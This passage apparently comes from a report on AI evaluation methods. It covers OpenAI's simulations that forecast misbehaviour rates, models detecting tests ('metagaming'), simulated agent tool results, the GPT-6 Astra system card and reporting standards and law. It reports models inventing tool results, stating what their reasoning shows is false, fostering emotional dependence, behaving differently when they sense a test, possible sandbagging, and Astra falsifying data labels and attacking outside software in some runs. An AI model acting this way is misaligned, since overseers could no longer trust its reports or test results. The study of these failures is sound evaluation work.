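The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 answers.

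| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
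| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did well on the first row, correctly predicting that the problem would roughly triple. Its worst failure is in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The row on emotional dependence is also worrying in light of the GPT-4o case, because this is one of the listed behaviours most closely related to sycophancy. The simulation predicted a slight fall, but the rate rose to two and a half times its earlier level.

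Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation did not predict behaviour better than assuming that nothing would change. It came closer for 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.66, which means roughly that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

Williams and colleagues explain that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which made a prediction of no change hard to improve on. The simulation was more accurate than that prediction in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This is partly because of how they chose the cases, since a prediction of no change is wrong by at least that factor in all of them.

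The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, but a high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others. Any method that gets the rough order right will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the paper's figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

### Were they really forecasts?

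Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were already in use. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The figures in the table come from this second set. Registering forecasts after the release is a much less serious problem than registering them after seeing the outcomes would have been.

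The March forecasts were the only ones the team made before a release, and they did not clearly beat either of the simpler methods. They came closer than the hard-prompt tests for seven of nine kinds of harmful content, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did significantly better than the hard prompts at first. The researchers then corrected errors in the figures they were comparing against, which made the simulation look worse. It still came closer than the hard prompts for six of the nine kinds (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

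### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 again on its own real conversations. Because the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the environment. They then measured the effect of the conversations by comparing this result with GPT-5.4's result on conversations taken from GPT-5.2.

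Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main problem was running the model with different software from the real product's, which they have since corrected. If they are right, later forecasts should be considerably better, though they didn't test this in the study.

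The conversations had a small effect, which is encouraging, but this result comes from replacing one model with a similar one a few months later. A new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask for, which could change the overall rate.

The rate after release also changes over time. For a typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes in the system prompt may explain some of this variation. A forecast can therefore be close one week and well off another, even though the model's weights are the same.

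### What the simulation can't see

The main study of OpenAI's models leaves out the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, along with temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A company that builds a product on the API therefore can't assume the forecasts apply to that product.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If Heron 2 did something disastrous once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one example. Even a rate of one in 200,000 would mean 5,000 cases in a product that handles a billion messages. OpenAI therefore keeps its deliberately hard tests, which look for rare failures directly, alongside the simulation.

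The comparison after release can also miss errors made by the graders. The same graders produce the forecast and the rate measured after release, so if a grader misses half of all lies in both places, the forecast will look accurate even though both numbers are too low. For some behaviours, the graders depend on reading the chain of thought, so they will miss more if future models reason less clearly or learn to hide their intentions.

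The audit for unknown problems has a promising but very short record. Williams and colleagues found that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, when the behaviour first appeared. But this is only one, fairly common behaviour, and they looked for it in hindsight. It is hard to say whether the audit would have caught GPT-4o's flattery. The replayed conversations would probably have contained plenty of it, but the audit would still have had to flag it as a fault.

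### One answer or a whole conversation?

The simulation produces only one new answer per conversation. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's researchers found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but they give no figures. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, seems to conflict with that finding. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company argues that people get harmful information out of a model step by step, so a safe first answer does not guarantee that the fifth will be safe.

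Anthropic bases this recommendation on experience, but there is also experimental evidence for it. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with attacks spread over several messages. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the models ranked differently under the two methods. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18 per cent of the time with one message and 73 per cent with several, while all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages.

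The two companies' positions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's simulation already includes long conversations, because it keeps all the earlier messages and replaces only the next answer. A test that sends a model one message with no history is much narrower. OpenAI was also estimating average rates among ordinary users, most of whom aren't making repeated attempts to get the model to misbehave. Extra turns could greatly improve a determined attacker's chances while barely changing that average.

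A simulation that keeps the earlier messages and replaces one answer could easily underestimate problems that build up over a conversation, because the old model wrote the earlier answers. Suppose a user tells Heron about a plan to quit work and live off lottery tickets, and Heron is sceptical for four turns. Heron 2 then writes the fifth answer in a conversation that is already sceptical. If Heron 2 had written every answer and encouraged the user a little more each time, the conversation might have gone much worse. Anthropic's automated auditor found this kind of drift in 2025, when models gradually began to encourage simulated users who appeared to have delusions.

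### Forecasts by outsiders

Only OpenAI has the private conversations that its forecasts rely on. To test whether outsiders could make similar forecasts, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models.

Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in about 64 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An outsider could therefore use it to tell common problems from rare ones, but would often be wrong about whether a new model was an improvement. It may also work less well for other companies' models, since all its conversations are with older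 versions of ChatGPT.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When the researchers hid it from the graders, the average error for the honesty-related behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison covered only a few behaviours, so this is weak evidence that the chain of thought doesn't matter. It almost certainly matters for some of them. For example, one grader looks for answers that contradict the model's chain of thought, which is very hard to detect without seeing it.

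### Can models tell a test from real use?

Replaying real conversations also avoids many of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured how obvious those clues are by giving complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitor check the model's reasoning for "metagaming", which means thinking about how someone will grade or supervise the work.

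| Source of the transcripts | Detector called it a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The detector was right 98.9 to 100 per cent of the time across all the traditional tests. Most of its mistakes about real use involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

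These figures show that a detector can easily recognise the tests when asked, but not that the model recognised them while working or acted differently as a result. The detector often relied on obvious format clues, such as an exam-style question, and these may matter little. In the AIME row, almost every transcript looked like a test, but the model rarely thought about the grading, and a maths problem has the same right answer whether or not it is part of a test.

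The problem is more serious in tests of honesty or obedience, where a model can choose to behave well when it thinks it is being tested. In the tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 26.8 per cent of transcripts, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. That average depends heavily on one of the 15 tests, which supplied more than half of the transcripts. In that test, the model was asked to sabotage safety research and mentioned being tested 44 per cent of the time. In 13 of the other 14 tests, the rate was 4 per cent or lower. A developer could therefore learn much more from the separate rates than from the average.

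*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The version on OpenAI's research blog reports that metagaming increased during the training of o3 and newer models.

### Which way does awareness push the results?

A study published on 3 November 2026 by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real Codex use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the reverse, that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

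Depending on the model, the reasoning described the situation as a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting the warning, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When a model instead guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for an attacker's hidden instruction.

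The guess may not explain the whole difference. Some warnings may have looked more genuine than others, which would have made models both more likely to guess correctly and more likely to obey. The researchers also caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones. Even so, a reader can't assume that a model which recognises a test will always behave worse in real use, because the effect depends on what the model thinks the tester wants.

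The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's December 2026 statement *How we measure alignment* says that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The ranking was therefore more reliable than the rates, as Bowman and colleagues argued about Anthropic's scores in 2025.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company sees this as weakening the evidence from its behavioural tests. It also worries about sandbagging, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly, either on someone's instructions or by its own choice. If the model did so to get released or to face less monitoring, the test would make it look safer than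 it was, which is the opposite of the error in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

### Simulating agents

Test awareness is harder to avoid when the new model is an agent. A chat answer needs only the earlier messages, but an agent may call hundreds of tools that read or change files and online services. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that OpenAI is trying to forecast, so another language model simulates the results of the tool calls.

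Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff using Codex with GPT-5.4. To make the invented results more realistic, they gave the simulating model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to some online services. They then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one as real 11.6 per cent of the time without these aids and 49.5 per cent with them; 50 per cent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

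Newer models may be better at telling simulated use from real use. In June, OpenAI wrote that models did not seem able to distinguish the two. In December, it warned that inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal that a task is artificial, and that models are getting better at spotting them. The June claim was based mainly on chat conversations and GPT-5.2, so it doesn't contradict the December warning, but its favourable result is a poor guide to how a newer agent will behave.

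The agent simulation also passed a check, though a weaker one than the chat version did. When the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use, which suggests that the simulated environment was realistic for that model. They also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they give no later figures from real use to check this against.

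This matters for the 0.063 per cent rate of serious flags in the GPT-6 Astra card, which comes from a similar simulation of staff Codex tasks. With only 34 flags, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 0.04 to 0.09 per cent. An error by a factor of 1.5, the median in the chat study, would give about the same range, and the worst errors in that study were far larger. The card also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is probably more reliable than the rate itself, because both models worked on the same kind of simulated tasks, but it could mislead if one model was better at detecting that the tool results were invented.

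## How should a report word its claims?

A developer can run a test well and still overstate the result. Typical examples are "the model is safe to deploy", "no failures were found" and "the model gives no meaningful help to attackers". These sentences leave out which version the developer tested, how the testers reached it, which filters were on, what scaffold and inputs they used, and where the result applies. Suppose the makers of Heron, the fictional model from earlier sections, want to publish all three sentences about Heron 2.

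### Three claims, rewritten

"Heron 2 is safe to deploy" combines a measurement with a decision. Tests can measure how often Heron 2 gives harmful answers, but somebody has to decide how many are acceptable. A better version keeps the two apart:

> We ran the release version of Heron 2 in a copy of our chat app, with the app's system prompt, filters and web search on. It answered 10,000 messages sampled from ordinary conversations with Heron 1 in June. Graders found 4 seriously harmful answers, or 0.04 per cent (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10 per cent). We consider this rate acceptable for adult users of the chat app. We have not tested Heron 2 as a coding agent or with other companies' system prompts.

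A reader can now dispute the decision without disputing the measurement. A company that wants to build on the API also learns that it needs to run its own tests.

"No failures were found" leaves out what counted as a failure and how many chances Heron 2 had to fail. If the sentence concerns a coding agent, it could become:

> We tested the release version of Heron 2 on 1,000 separate coding tasks, drawn at random from our own engineers' requests in June. It ran through our API in our standard coding scaffold, with command-line access and the usual system prompt, but without the filter that blocks risky commands. It never deleted a file outside its assigned folder. For tasks drawn in the same way, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such deletions is about 0.3%.

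The new version rules out only one kind of failure. It doesn't imply that Heron 2 avoided others, such as leaking a password during the same tasks.

"Heron 2 gives no meaningful help to attackers" is the hardest of the three to support, because help is a comparison. The developer has to specify who the attackers are, what they could do without the model, and how much improvement would be meaningful. Suppose its evidence is a small study with students:

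> Eighty computing students each had one day to break into a practice network with no defenders. All could search the web. Half could also use a helpful-only variant of the final Heron 2, through a chat window with command-line tools and no filters. They wrote their own prompts. Twelve of the 40 students with access to Heron 2 succeeded, and 11 of the 40 without access did. The study is too small to rule out a gain of 20 percentage points.

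Rewriting the claim shows that the developer had no basis for the original. The observed difference is 2.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −17 to 22, so Heron 2 may have helped a great deal. With 400 students in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −4 to 9. If the developer had decided beforehand that a gain of less than 10 points was not meaningful, it could claim that Heron 2 gave no meaningful help to students like these on this kind of network. It still couldn't claim this about experts or students with better tools.

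### What does a clean result show?

The 0.3 per cent limit in the coding claim comes from a short calculation. If Heron 2 fails in a share *p* of tasks, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tasks without failing is:

chance of a clean result = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tasks is about 5 per cent. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so 0.3 per cent is the 95% upper limit. The hospital's earlier rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases, closely approximates this limit. The true rate may be zero, but the result is also compatible with almost 3,000 failures in a million tasks.

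The limit is correct only if the trials were independent. If the developer had run 50 tasks 20 times each, and Heron 2 nearly always did the same thing on the same task, the 1,000 trials would have provided little more information than 50, for which the upper limit is about 5.8 per cent. The developer also has to be able to recognise a failure. If its checks catch only half of all wrongful deletions, the limit for 1,000 tasks doubles to 0.6 per cent.

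The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Requests from the developer's own engineers may be tidier than customers' requests, and an attacker searches for a request that works rather than drawing one at random.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much the inputs can matter. Apollo Research gave a near-final version of Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. In 20,000 further runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra falsified nothing. Those runs give a 95% upper limit of about 0.015 per cent on the falsification rate, but that limit would not have held for the same task without the explanation, where the observed rate was about 11 times as high.

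More trials can narrow the confidence interval for a model's behaviour under test and still reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

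### The correction to the GPT-6 Astra card

Soon after releasing Astra, OpenAI qualified its wording of clean results. As of 3 September 2026, the summary of the alignment results in OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* ended with the comparison of serious flags for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the full card, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it alongside the remaining failures, the signs of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The summary in the corrected card now mentions evaluation awareness too.

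The general caution is true of any test, so it helps readers more when OpenAI applies it to a particular result. Astra never attacked the unauthorised targets in OpenAI's honeypot tests. OpenAI explains in the corrected card that the test covered only two planted services, during unusually difficult challenges, and so provides limited evidence about other tasks. This claim would fit the evidence: "Without production safeguards, Astra did not attack either of two planted services while it attempted the hardest tasks in ExploitGym."

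The same card shows why the narrower wording is better. A few pages after the honeypot result, it reports that Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. A reader who took the honeypot result to mean that Astra respects limits in general would have been wrong.

OpenAI also explained how its tests relate to Astra's training, which matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training. OpenAI built two of the tests, on respecting warnings and on accepting a blocked command, after it finished training Astra. It developed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face breach and did not build training exercises to match it, although the training penalised cheating in other tasks. Astra's clean result on the honeypots is therefore some evidence that it had learned something broader than how to pass that test.

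The dated change log lets anyone who has quoted a score find out if it has since changed. On 22 September, OpenAI used it to announce that it had corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests after finding a configuration error. If a developer replaces a number without a note, two readers can quote different scores from what appears to be the same report.

### What do reporting standards ask for?

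Of the three proposals compared here, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for tests of chemical and biological abilities, most closely matches the rewritten claims. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose 28 criteria, which they refined with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report can earn one point, half a point or none for each criterion.

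Under STREAM, a developer has to identify the exact version it tested and explain whether it matches the released one. If it tested only an earlier version, full credit requires an estimate of how the two versions differ in ability. The developer also has to list the safeguards that were on during each test, report any attempts to get round them, and describe the prompts, tools and scaffold. For every score, it has to give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. It should also give results under other conditions, such as with different safeguards, or explain why it has none.

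STREAM also covers how to interpret a score. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test about laboratory work on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. The test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60 per cent almost certainly lacks expert-level skill. A higher score shows only that the model needs further testing. The developer should state such thresholds and whether it set them before running the test. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the developer chose a threshold that its model had already met. The Heron study has the same weakness if the developer picks the 10-point threshold after seeing the results.

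A high STREAM score doesn't mean that a model is safe, or even that the tests were good. A developer could earn full marks by describing a poor test accurately. That would still be an improvement, because readers could see that the test was poor. STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks, apart from preliminary guidance on studies of how much a model helps people, like the one with the Heron students.

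*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) takes a more permissive approach. Its system automatically gathers published results, records the details it can find and marks those that are missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold in about half of cases.

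The cards also link each score to the exact test behind it. In one example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in the MATH-500 version. But the reproducibility check relies mainly on settings such as the prompt template and maximum answer length, so a result could pass even if nobody recorded which filters were on.

The third proposal, from Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee's *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), concerns AI systems that make judgements about people. In their example, an employer's system accurately predicts how long staff will stay. If the employer rejects an applicant as lazy because the system predicts a short stay, the employer has gone beyond the evidence, since people also leave jobs over poor conditions or better offers.

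Mukundan and colleagues divide the problem into three parts, which also fit claims about Heron 2:

- Construct validity asks whether a test measures what its name suggests. The coding test measured deletions outside a folder, so calling the result "safety" would be a mistake.
- Internal validity asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion within the setting studied. In the student study, the comparison would fail if the more skilled students had chosen to use Heron 2.
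- External validity asks whether the conclusion holds for other people, times and places, such as a company with a security team.

They want institutions to prepare a "Validity Case", which states the claim, the evidence and the limits of its use. It also sets out what will happen if the justification fails, such as narrowing the permitted use or withdrawing the claim. For example, a developer could promise to withdraw a claim of "no meaningful help" if a larger study finds a gain of more than 10 points. STREAM has a similar criterion, under which developers state what result would prove their conclusions wrong.

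Evaluation Cards are permissive, so they can cover thousands of models quickly and show which details are missing, but they can't make a developer supply those details. STREAM has much stricter requirements, which makes it more useful for the few results on which a release decision depends.

### What does the law require?

All three proposals are voluntary. The EU and California have rules on safety reports for advanced models, but they leave most of the wording to developers.

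The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, the experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, which is binding. The chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", not to AI systems. A report written under it is therefore about a model, even if most people use that model inside a product.

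Companies that sign the Code must always assess four kinds of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies must submit a report before releasing a model, covering their risk analysis, safeguards, external evaluations and the model's behaviour. They must also update the report as the risks change.

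The Code has fairly strong rules on evaluators' access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and give those evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's gradients, its chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if it has shown that its model is comparably safe to an existing one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The terms "adequate", "comparably" and "reasonable" are all open to interpretation.

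The public sees less than regulators do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the public reports as summaries, and calls even these a significant improvement on current practice. But a summary can easily omit the test conditions, so its claims could be careless even when the full report to regulators is not.

California's SB 53 puts more emphasis on publication, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card.

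The law has almost no rules on how to describe a test, as a comparison with STREAM makes clear.

| Information | STREAM | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact version tested, and whether it matches the released one | Release date of the model |
| Safeguards | Those on during each test, and attempts to get round them | Not specified |
| Scaffold and tools | Both, with limits on computing time or text | Not specified |
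| Test questions | Number, format and at least one example | Not specified |
| Uncertainty | A range or similar measure, and the number of runs | Not specified |
| Outside parties | The developer's role in any jointly built test | Extent of evaluators' involvement |

SB 53 encourages developers to follow industry best practice in these disclosures but does not require it. Large developers also explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modified model needs a new report, so an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic might not trigger one.

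The law does forbid a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The third Heron claim could break this rule if it concerned a catastrophic attack and the developer knew how weak its evidence was. The rule would not normally cover an equally weak claim about deleted files. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added the good-faith exception late in the process and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

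SB 53 also doesn't require independent checks of what developers publish. According to another California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without such checks, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This concern is reasonable, because an official who reads "no failures were found" can't tell whether the claim is misleading without knowing how many tests the developer ran.

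The California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* provides for large developers to send the state a confidential summary of their risk assessments for models in internal use, by default every three months. The public may therefore learn little about internal use, the setting in which the Hugging Face breach began.

### Can a report disclose too much?

Developers can reasonably object that detailed reports may help attackers, but the risk depends on which details a report includes. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a developer ran 1,000 trials with its filters off, but could gain a lot from a list of prompts that got past those filters. Most of the details added in the rewritten Heron claims are of little use to attackers.

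McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show details too sensitive to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. They also show how to publish a dangerous test question with the pathogen and laboratory steps blacked out, while still indicating how long and difficult it is. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with national institutes, so the arrangement would not be entirely new.

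It works less well for trade secrets, because the developer has a commercial interest in what it withholds. SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets as well as for security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers know that something is missing, but not whether it would change the conclusion. An outside body can help with that only if it states whether the hidden evidence supports the claim, not just that it received the documents.

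Another objection is that this takes too much work. Developers write these reports under intense commercial pressure, and Reuel and colleagues point out that people have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Their system therefore extracts most details from existing records. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. The testers needed most of the information in the Heron claims to run the tests anyway.

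If every sentence comes with a warning that results may not generalise, a report can become impossible to criticise because it no longer claims anything. Readers will also learn to skip the warnings. Stating the test conditions within the claim avoids some of this. Another tester could disprove a narrow claim like "no wrongful deletions in 1,000 of our engineers' tasks", but not a caveat like "these results may not reflect real-world performance."

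Developers can also make predictions. STREAM asks them to forecast how well their models will do in the near future, and OpenAI's deployment simulations show that a company can compare its forecast with what happens after release. Heron's developer could write: "In the first month, we expect between 1 and 10 seriously harmful answers per 10,000 in the chat app. If the rate is higher, we will restore Heron 1 while we investigate." A forecast of between 0 and 1,000 would be safer for the developer, but readers would see that it was worthless.
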